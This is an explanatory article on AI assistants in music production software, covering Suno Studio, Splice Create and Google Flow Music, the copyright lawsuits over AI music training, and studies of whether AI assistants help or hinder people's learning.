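In *Ableton Live 13 hands-on*, Kirn (2026) wrote that the public beta came with "no mention of AI" and that some readers would like this. Live 13 has a drum synthesizer, a step sequencer for building patterns on a grid, and new effects. It also adds ARA 2, which gives plug-ins deeper access to the recordings in a project, so users can correct a vocal's tuning without leaving Live.

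Kirn's article doesn't report why Ableton left AI out. The company may have doubts about assistants, may still be working on one, or may have decided that its customers would rather hear about instruments. After seeing the reaction to Waveform, a rival could reasonably expect some goodwill from an announcement that doesn't mention AI.

Live does have some AI features, though. Version 12.3 added stem separation and Splice's Search with Sound, which both rely on machine learning. ARA 2 will also make some AI plug-ins easier to use in Live, including a voice synthesizer that Kirn already uses. But Ableton has not built in an assistant that talks to the user and changes the project. Users can add Melosurf's assistant if they want one, and otherwise never have to see it. This is close to what the Waveform tester asked for, although it depends on a small company updating its add-on each time Ableton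 changes Live.

### What each assistant does

The table covers the built-in assistants and, for Splice Create, the commands and AI tools that accompany Rheo. The entries for Splice Create and Logic Pro are based mostly on announced features, while those for Fender Studio Pro are based on Sound On Sound's test.

| Program | Answers questions | Analyses audio | Edits the project | Supplies sounds |
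|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fender Studio Pro 8.1 | Yes, on the program and on production | No sign of it in the test | No sign of it in the test | No, but the separate Moises panel generates parts |
| Waveform 14.1 | Yes, on the program, production and composition | Yes: loudness, true peak and masking | Yes, by adding MIDI parts and running scripts | Writes MIDI for the user's own instruments |
| Logic Pro 13 | Yes, on the program and on production | Can isolate drums, but Apple gives no examples of judging a mix | Yes: tracks, effects, regions and arrangement | Yes: loops, instruments and chord progressions |
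| Splice Create | Yes, on sounds, technique and the program | Matches samples to the project, with no mix measurements announced | Yes, by voice or text | Yes: Splice's catalogue, altered samples and generated MIDI |

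## Suno Studio: generating the audio instead of choosing it

Suno's first product turned a short written prompt into a complete song. Its DAW, Suno Studio, generates one part at a time. The user asks for a bassline, a model generates new audio, and the user edits it on a timeline alongside the other tracks. In Splice Create, the same request could bring up existing recordings by musicians.

Suno launched Studio in September 2025. It grew out of WavTool, a browser-based DAW that Suno had bought earlier that year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar*. At first, users could edit only audio. *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026) announced MIDI editing, a synthesizer, effects and a chat bar that takes requests in ordinary language. Studio still can't load VST or AU plug-ins, but the chat bar can build an effect from a user's description.

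Studio comes only with Suno's Premier plan, which costs $30 a month, or $24 a month on annual billing. The $30 price is about three times the introductory price of Splice's Create Pro. Since September 2026, Suno has limited Premier subscribers to 60 song downloads a month to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. But exports from Studio have no limit, so the cap mostly slows bulk exporting by Premier subscribers.

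### From a prompt to a bassline

In its help page, *Introducing Suno Studio 2.0*, Suno explains only briefly how its system works. It says the system synthesizes audio "from a description, reference, or musical constraints". Most music models published by researchers work in one of two ways, and Suno's probably resembles one of them.

Both methods start by compressing the audio. Eight bars at 120 beats per minute last 16 seconds, which a stereo file at Studio's export quality stores as 1,536,000 numbers. A neural network can reduce these to a few thousand. For example, 50 steps per second with four numbers per step comes to 3,200. The model generates music in this compressed form, and another network turns the result back into sound.

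Training adjusts the model on many recordings and their descriptions until it can predict which sounds go with which words. Some models generate a new part piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Others start with random noise and refine the whole passage over many steps. Both methods involve chance, so the same prompt produces a different bassline each time.

Many models also use a trick to follow the prompt more closely. They make each prediction once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

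$$s = s_0 + w(s_1 - s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is a possible sound's score without the prompt, $s_1$ is its score with the prompt, and $w$ sets the strength of the prompt's effect. Suppose the words "slap bass" raise the score of a sharp, snapping note from 1 to 1.5. If $w$ is 3, the final score is 2.5, and the model is much more likely to produce that note. Raising $w$ further makes the results follow the prompt more closely, but it also makes them less varied and can make them sound unnatural.

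To generate a bassline that fits existing drums, the model needs the drums as input along with the text. Researchers can train it on songs with separate stems by hiding the bass and having the model reconstruct it from the other stems. Stem-JEPA, the research system that searches real recordings for a missing part, was trained in a similar way. A generator creates the part itself, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

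Suno also learns from its customers. It generates two versions of every song and records signs of which one the user prefers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). This should make the average result more pleasing, and it could make odd basslines rarer if most people reject them.

### Eight bars in each program

Suppose a user wants eight bars of drums and bass in A minor at 120 beats per minute. The drums should be dry and funky, and the bass should leave room for a vocal.

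In Suno Studio, the user sets the tempo and types "dry funk drums, tight snare, no cymbals" into the chat bar. Studio generates two clips, and the user listens to both, keeps one, and checks its timing, because Suno warns that new parts can fall slightly ahead of or behind the beat. A sixteenth note lasts 125 milliseconds at this tempo, so a clip that starts 60 milliseconds late is off by almost half a sixteenth note, which would spoil a funk groove. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) describes better detection of the first beat and a way to stretch a clip by dragging it.

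The user could also request the bass in words, and the model would determine its notes. Or the user can play a bassline on the computer keyboard, record it as MIDI and ask Studio to generate an audio version. That way, the user controls the notes and rhythm, while the model supplies the tone and small performance details.

If a generated bassline contains a wrong note, the user can drag the clip onto a MIDI track to transcribe it, then correct the note. Studio's synthesizer can play the corrected part, but it won't sound like the original bass. The model can also generate audio from the corrected MIDI, but that creates a new performance, in which other details may change.

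Finally, the user exports the drums and bass as separate WAV files. It is less clear whether they can still export MIDI. Suno (2025) offered MIDI export at launch, and Dubspot's *Suno Studio 2.0 Adds MIDI, a Synth, and Unlimited Stem Export* recommends it to people who want to finish a song with their own instruments. However, Suno's help page lists only audio export formats.

Judging by the announced features, a Splice Create user would ask for a dry funk drum loop and listen to several recordings from the catalogue. The DAW would adjust the chosen loop to 120 beats per minute. If every suitable loop had cymbals, the user would have to accept them, keep searching or build the beat from single drum sounds. For the bass, the user could choose a recorded loop that matches the drums, or have the program generate MIDI and pick an instrument to play it. If a recorded loop had a wrong note, the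 user might try Variations or look for another.

| Part | The user decides | The software decides | Where the sound comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drums from a prompt, Suno Studio | The description, and which of two clips to keep | The pattern, the kit and the playing | New audio from the model |
| Bass from the user's MIDI, Suno Studio | The notes and rhythm | The tone and details of the performance | New audio from the model |
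| Drum loop, Splice Create | Which recording to use | Which recordings to suggest | A musician's recording |
| Bass from generated MIDI, Splice Create | The instrument and any corrections | The first version of the notes | A sampled instrument or synthesizer |

A Suno user who plays the bassline makes more of the musical decisions than a Splice user who accepts two suggested loops. Splice's advantage is that its users know a person played the loops and the licence covers them. Suno users depend on a model whose training data has led to lawsuits.

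### What reviewers found

TechRadar's *I tried Suno Studio* tested the 2025 version by making three songs. For the first, the reviewer generated a pop song, gave it a 1950s rock and roll feel and swapped in drums from another result, which was easy. The second was a synthwave song about driving at night. The reviewer disliked most of the results but kept the bass and the singer's voice, and had Studio build another song around them. The third, an orchestral superhero theme, still sounded at least slightly generic after each of several rounds of changes.

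TechRadar's reviewer felt that none of the songs came alive without some human involvement, and concluded that Studio could greatly help artists who know what they are doing but might disappoint someone who wants a "one-click hitmaker".

Sakkinen, who tried Studio before version 2.0, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Sakkinen wrote that Studio might do for a wedding song with the couple's names in the lyrics, but was hopeless for people who can compose and arrange and know what they want. Sakkinen also found the editing tools far worse than those of BandLab, another browser-based DAW, and had no use for Studio's "bad quality" clips.

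The two reviewers may have wanted different things. TechRadar's reviewer started with a style and kept whatever sounded good. Someone with a particular bassline in mind had to describe it in words and might not get it. Version 2.0 should help, since the user can now play the notes, but it doesn't address Sakkinen's complaint about sound quality. Suno has since replaced its models, so that complaint may be out of date.

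The Verge's *Suno is trying to look more like a real music production tool* found version 2.0 closer to an actual DAW, but called its synthesizer basic and the lack of third-party plug-ins a drawback. Dubspot, which relied on Suno's documentation and did not test the program, called 2.0 the first version that behaves like a small DAW, but warned readers not to treat it as a replacement for the DAW they own.

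### Google generates the instrument too

Google's Flow Music includes a tool called Spaces, which builds instruments, effects and small music apps from users' descriptions. A user might ask for a drum machine with a slider that makes the rhythm looser, then play it and share it with others, who can modify it. In July 2026, Google added song generation, editing and stem separation to Spaces, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*. A musician can therefore generate a part, or generate an instrument and play the part themselves.

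Flow Music began in 2022 as an open-source project called Riffusion. Google bought it in February 2026 and, in July, introduced a new model for it, Lyria 3.5 (Google, 2026). Google adds an inaudible watermark, SynthID, to the music so that software can identify it.

### Does a prompt count as making music?

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, argues that generation lets more people make music. In *Introducing v6*, he writes that the company began with the belief that more people should experience "the joy of making music" (Shulman, 2026). TechRadar found that humming was enough to start a song in Studio, so someone who has never learned an instrument could hear their own tune with accompaniment. Suno also offers everyone a free model, v6-mini.

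This argument applies better to Suno's basic song generator than to Studio, which comes only with the most expensive plan. People with little money can already use a free DAW such as Device, although they would have to learn how to use it.

In *Suno Studio*, Schmahl welcomed a tool that could get producers out of their habits, but worried that music would become interchangeable as more generated stems circulate. Readers' comments were harsher: a film and television composer wanted all AI music platforms banned, and another reader thought people who use them were missing out on the joy of playing. Shulman appeals to the same joy, so they disagree partly about whether writing a prompt and choosing between two results is enough to provide it.

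Phipps, Suno's product manager for Studio, partly agrees with the critics, writing that people put themselves into music through "hundreds of tiny instinctive choices", and that prompts are good for inspiration but "no substitute" for playing a part. Studio 2.0 reflects that view, since most of its new features let users do more by hand.

Many listeners evidently want to know whether AI made a song, even if they can't tell by listening. According to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*, a survey by the French streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos found that 97 per cent of respondents couldn't distinguish AI music from music people had made, yet 80 per cent wanted clear labels. That casts doubt on the view of one producer who commented on Schmahl's article. The producer doesn't use AI but had no objection to others using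 it, on the grounds that listeners only care whether they like a song.

Musicians and record companies also object that AI companies trained their models on recordings without permission or payment and then sold a service that competes with those recordings. Several courts are considering that complaint.

### The lawsuits and the licences

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston in June 2024, naming 560 recordings. Warner settled in November 2025 and licensed its music to Suno. Universal and Sony continued the case and tried to add 61,026 works after gaining access to Suno's training data. The judge refused and suggested a separate case. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they filed one on 18 September, covering 60,202 recordings.

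US law generally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If every recording in the second case qualified, the total would be at least $45 million and could reach $9 billion. Investors recently valued Suno at $5.4 billion, according to *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

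PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits training on millions of recordings and downloading audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, but denies that this was illegal. Suno's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. It argues that it made the copies out of public view and used them to create a new product. It also accuses the labels of trying to extend a monopoly over music.

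Courts weigh several factors in fair use cases, including the effect on the market for the original work. The labels argue that generated music dilutes that market, and that large numbers of new songs can harm a musician even if none copies that musician's work. They also claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Because this claim concerns how Suno obtained the recordings, the labels could in principle win on it even if the training was fair use.

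A fair use ruling is still some way off, because the schedule the judge set on 30 October gives the parties until 22 June 2027 to file the motions that could decide the first case. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) had expected the ruling in the summer of 2026. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno wants the second case to wait for that ruling.

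The German music rights organisation GEMA won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July. Suno also faces cases from similar organisations in Denmark and Canada, and a US claim from the publisher Round Hill Music that could reach $1 billion. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have sued over the alleged use of their names and likenesses. Independent musicians are suing Google, which they say trained Lyria 3 on their recordings from YouTube.

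Suno signed licences with the music companies BMG and Believe in August and September 2026. On 9 September it released its v6 models and retired the older ones, as it had agreed in the Warner settlement. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, says the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels dispute this and accuse Suno of training v6 indirectly on unlicensed music.

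Suno's rival Udio settled with Universal and Warner in 2025, but Sony was still suing it as of June 2026. Sony has since filed a second case in New York against an AI music company, presumably Udio. According to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*, the case covers thousands of recordings.

A licence from a record company doesn't guarantee that the musicians who played on its records will be paid. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the proceeds of their AI settlements. Suno says it is developing products based on individual artists, who could opt in and would be paid if they did. Splice's system is more direct, because each payment is tied to a particular musician's loop.

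### Nearly 90,000 tracks a day

Deezer (2025) reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, about 34 per cent of new uploads. By October 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. At that rate, Deezer would receive about 33 million such tracks a year.

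AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3 per cent of streams on Deezer. Deezer (2026) found that up to 85 per cent of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used software to play them and collect royalties. If that share still held, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks would be as low as 0.15–0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer.

These figures matter to the argument about market dilution. The labels' second complaint cites Deezer's upload numbers as evidence of a flood, but Suno could reply that the streaming numbers show hardly anyone is listening. The labels could still argue that the share of streams may grow, or that musicians lose work in other ways, such as when a company generates background music for an advertisement.

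Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. Its label probably wouldn't apply to a track that Rheo assembled from human-made samples, even if the user did nothing but ask for it. Deezer (2025) describes methods that look for signatures of synthetic audio, and a recording of a drummer shouldn't contain any. AI-generated MIDI played by a sampled instrument would also escape detection, because the detector examines only the sound. Variations is a harder case because it produces new audio, but one altered loop among several ordinary recordings wouldn't make the whole track AI-generated.

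A musician could write every note of a song in MIDI and have Suno Studio turn each part into audio, and the song could still receive the label that Rheo's track avoided.

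## Do people learn from an AI that can do the task for them?

Splice presents Splice Create as a way for producers to build their skills, but a user who wants a compressor on a vocal can ask Rheo to add one. No one seems to have published a test of whether people who use the program become better producers. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, physics and programming, where researchers gave people an AI system and then measured what they learned.

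### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in late 2023. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, with GPT Tutor, a version designed to protect learning. Each of the four 90-minute sessions began with a normal mathematics lesson. The students then practised with one of the chatbots or with only their textbook and notes. Finally, everyone took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes.

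Students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group during practice but 17 per cent lower on the exam. Both figures are relative. For example, if the textbook group had averaged 40 out of 100 each time, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 59 during practice and 33 on the exam.

In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. Perhaps the students learned less because they copied wrong answers, and a more accurate chatbot would have done no harm.

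An experiment with programmers makes that less likely. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code for both tasks, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

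The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 per cent of the available marks. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

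The groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to correct the misunderstanding before they could continue.

Students and programmers also differed in how well they judged their own progress. Students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. Programmers with AI rated their learning lower than those without it did, and some regretted not paying more attention to how Trio worked.

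### When the AI gives hints

GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints one step at a time. Students who used it scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam. The hints and the accurate solutions together prevented nearly all the harm, but they didn't help students learn more than a textbook did.

An AI physics tutor at Harvard had better results. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a trial by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues with 194 students. In the first week, half attended a class on one topic while the others studied it at home with the AI tutor. The groups swapped the next week for a new topic. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems together and got feedback from the instructor.

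On tests after the lessons, students averaged 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. Harvard reports that the tutor roughly doubled their learning gains, which implies a starting score of about 2.8 and gains of 1.6 and 0.8 points. These figures are preliminary and predate the study's 2025 publication in *Scientific Reports*.

KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* lists some of the tutor's instructions, which were to keep its replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Like GPT Tutor, it had the correct solutions.

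The results probably differ partly because the Harvard tutor taught a whole lesson and students could go at their own pace. In Turkey, every group had already heard the teacher explain the topic, which left less for GPT Tutor to add. The Harvard trial also compared studying alone at home with studying in a group, so the AI may not have caused all of the gain. Students took each test at the end of the lesson, so the scores don't show what they remembered a month later.

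These experiments also show that results depend heavily on when researchers measure success. If Bastani and colleagues had looked only at practice scores, GPT Base would have seemed to help. A music company could make that mistake by counting only how many songs its users finish with an assistant.

### Asking for code and asking why

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they used the assistant.

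| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
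| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so the table can't show that asking questions caused their higher scores. Still, some people learned a good deal while using an assistant that could have done the whole task for them.

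People who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same on the quiz. Doing the physical steps of a task may therefore teach little if someone else has already made the decisions.

### Music studies have measured other things

None of the studies found from 2025 and 2026 clearly measures whether people who learn music production or composition with AI can later do it better without AI. They mostly measure how people feel about a tool or what they can do while using it.

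Elkins and colleagues asked 21 people to rate DAWZY, an assistant that edits REAPER projects. It averaged 4.38 out of 5 for learning, and its lowest rating was 3.81, for control. The learning rating is encouraging, but the students in Turkey also felt they were learning.

*ComposeOn Academy* (2025) comes closer to measuring skill. It describes a program that continues a user's melody and explains the new chords and rhythms at a beginner, intermediate or advanced level. Ten people used both this program and Suno, and answered the same music theory questions before and after. They reported more confidence and willingness to compose. But the study had no group without AI, and people can improve on a test just by taking it twice. Someone who can name a chord progression also may not be able to write a good one.

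*MusicScaffold* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 60 students aged 12 to 14 who made music with Suno and Udio in class for four weeks. Their teacher rated each prompt from 1, for a plain emotion such as "happy", to 5, for a precise musical instruction. About 87 per cent of prompts scored 1 or 2. Most students wanted richer music but didn't know what else to change. One student could only think of slowing a melody down to make it "warmer".

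Hu and colleagues then built a tool that turns a word like "happiness" into choices such as a major key and a fast tempo, and prompts students to think about why those choices work. They report that the tool made students more confident and their ideas more specific. This is good evidence that an assistant can help beginners express what they want, but weaker evidence that they could write a happy melody on their own a month later.

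### Two ways to add a compressor

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a vocal that is too quiet in the verse and too loud in the chorus. The quiet words reach −20 dB and the loud ones −6 dB. A compressor turns down sound above a chosen level, the threshold. If the threshold is $T$ and the ratio is $R$, a sound at a level $L$ above the threshold comes out at

$$T + \frac{L-T}{R}$$

With a threshold of −18 dB and a ratio of 4, the loud words drop to −15 dB and the quiet words stay the same. This shrinks the gap between them from 14 dB to 5 dB, so the user can turn up the whole vocal without making the chorus too loud.

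Ana follows Point Mode, which guides her through adding the compressor. If the lesson only tells her to set the threshold to −18 and the ratio to 4, she may learn where the controls are but not why those settings suit her vocal. She would be in much the same position as the programmers who typed out the assistant's code. She would probably learn more if the lesson asked her to choose a threshold, listen, and predict what would happen if she lowered it. Synthtopia's description of Point Mode doesn't mention such exercises.

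Ben asks Rheo to even out the vocal, and Rheo adds a compressor with the same settings. If he moves straight on, he has a better vocal but has probably learned very little. In his next song, the singer might be quieter and never reach −18 dB, so those settings would do nothing. Ben would have to ask Rheo again, while someone who understood thresholds could fix the problem in seconds.

But Ben could also ask why Rheo chose −18 dB, then move the threshold and listen to the result. He might then learn more than Ana. The two programmers who used their assistant this way had the highest average quiz score, though two people are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

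Splice could encourage this by having Rheo give a short reason for each change and suggest one control to try. It could also offer a setting in which Rheo gives a hint before it acts. The hints would annoy someone with a deadline, so users should be able to turn them off. GPT Tutor relied on fairly simple background instructions, so a basic version probably wouldn't be hard to build.

### How much carries over to music

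The results probably apply best to technical knowledge, such as what a threshold does or why a recording distorts. Like programming questions, these have right answers, and a person who never has to work them out has less reason to remember them. Rheo also requires less of the user than the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because it can change the project itself and the user doesn't have to paste anything. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to have a larger effect on learning.

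Faulty code often stops with an error message, but an over-compressed vocal still plays, and a beginner may not notice anything wrong. Beginners who work alone in a DAW may therefore learn less from their mistakes than the programmers did. That makes a good tutor more valuable, but it could also mean that people who hand tasks to Rheo miss out on less learning.

Taste is even harder for an AI to teach, because GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor both had the correct solutions, but nobody can give Rheo the correct bassline for an unfinished song. Kestin told KQED that AI suits introductory material because teaching it takes little knowledge of the student, while a human teacher can use much more context and judgement. On that view, Rheo should be better at explaining compression than at helping someone develop a style.

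Ben at least hears the result of every request. After 50 vocals, he might have a good ear for compression without ever having set a threshold. School mathematics has no real equivalent, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that the results carry over fully.

Research on other subjects helps only a little. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis that combines many studies, found no significant difference in AI's effect between disciplines, but that doesn't prove the effect is the same in all of them or in music. Surgery may be a closer comparison, because experts judge a practical performance. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 participants and found that AI tutoring raised experts' ratings by 0.20 points more than human instruction did. The researchers had low certainty in this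 result, and the AI systems taught people to operate rather than operating for them.

How much people learn also depends on their motivation. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to master Trio. Someone who makes music for pleasure may be much more curious, or may care only about finishing the song. The experiments were also short, and learning to mix well usually takes years.

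### Some people just want the track

Many users may never have wanted to learn compression. Someone making a song for a friend's birthday needs it to sound good by then, and the friend won't care whether the user or the AI set the compressor's threshold. Professional musicians also hire mixing engineers for work they could learn to do themselves.

This is a good reply, and there is evidence from programming that AI can help people finish more work. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an AI assistant increased the number of tasks completed by about 26 per cent on average. Less experienced developers gained more. It also cites a trial in which AI made experienced developers about 19 per cent slower on projects they knew well, so asking Rheo may not save an expert producer time.

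The same article distinguishes between getting a satisfactory product and still understanding it well enough to know how it could fail. That understanding is essential for scientific software, because a hidden error can produce a false result, but a badly compressed birthday song does very little harm. The user needs more skill if they want to sell the song, work with other musicians, or fix something that Rheo gets wrong.

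Handing over one task could also help someone learn another. A songwriter who leaves the compressor to Rheo might spend the extra hour on melodies and get better at writing them. For many users, this may be the best argument for an assistant, but none of these experiments tested it, since they measured only the skill that the AI could replace.

Still, the reply is a defense of Splice Create only as a useful tool. Splice also claims that it builds skills, and the company could test that claim.

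### A trial of Splice's claim

A trial could recruit beginners who want to learn production and randomly assign them to four versions of Splice Create: the normal program, one with only Point Mode, one with only Rheo, and one with neither. All four groups would have the manual and ordinary online videos. Splice would need to supply the altered versions, but independent researchers should run the trial and publish their main measure before the trial starts.

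For a comparison between two groups, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, divided by the typical spread of people's scores. Groups of this size give the trial about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference that large. Shen and Tamkin's gap was 0.74 on this scale. To detect a gap of 0.5, the trial would need 64 people per group, or 256 in total. If a fifth of participants might drop out, it should start with 320.

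Participants would first finish a short, rough song without AI as a baseline. They would then complete one task a week for eight weeks, such as evening out a vocal or writing a bassline. They should be free to use their version's features as they like, because a tutorial can't help people who skip it. KQED notes that students often ignored earlier educational software, and that the Harvard sessions took place at set times under supervision.

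The main test would come a month after the last task, with Rheo and Point Mode turned off for everyone. Participants would have to find and repair one planted fault in each of ten short mixes, such as a bass note in the wrong key or a compressor with its threshold set too high to have any effect. Programmers who had used AI did worst on questions like these, and researchers can score most of the answers objectively.

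Participants would also have an hour to turn a set of unfamiliar recordings into a song. Experienced producers would rate the songs without knowing who made them or which version the participant had used. The researchers should play all the songs at the same loudness, because listeners often prefer the louder of two similar recordings. A short task in another DAW would help show whether people had learned about compression or only where to find the control in Splice.

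Recording screens would be important. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and warnings didn't solve the problem. Music students could just as easily ask a chatbot on their phones, so the final test should take place in a supervised room.

The researchers should also rate the songs people make during the eight weeks and compare them with those from the final test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that students' scores on assignments with AI can't fairly be compared with scores on exams without it, because the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. Using similar songwriting tasks both times would reduce that problem, and comparing the four groups on the same final test would avoid most of it.

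Splice's claim would have strong support if people with the normal program did better on the final test than people with neither feature. If the Rheo group made the best songs during the eight weeks but repaired the fewest faults afterwards, the result would match the pattern from Turkey and give Splice a good reason to make Rheo explain more. If all four groups did equally well on the final test, Rheo would not have held beginners back, and those who only wanted a finished track could use it without worry.
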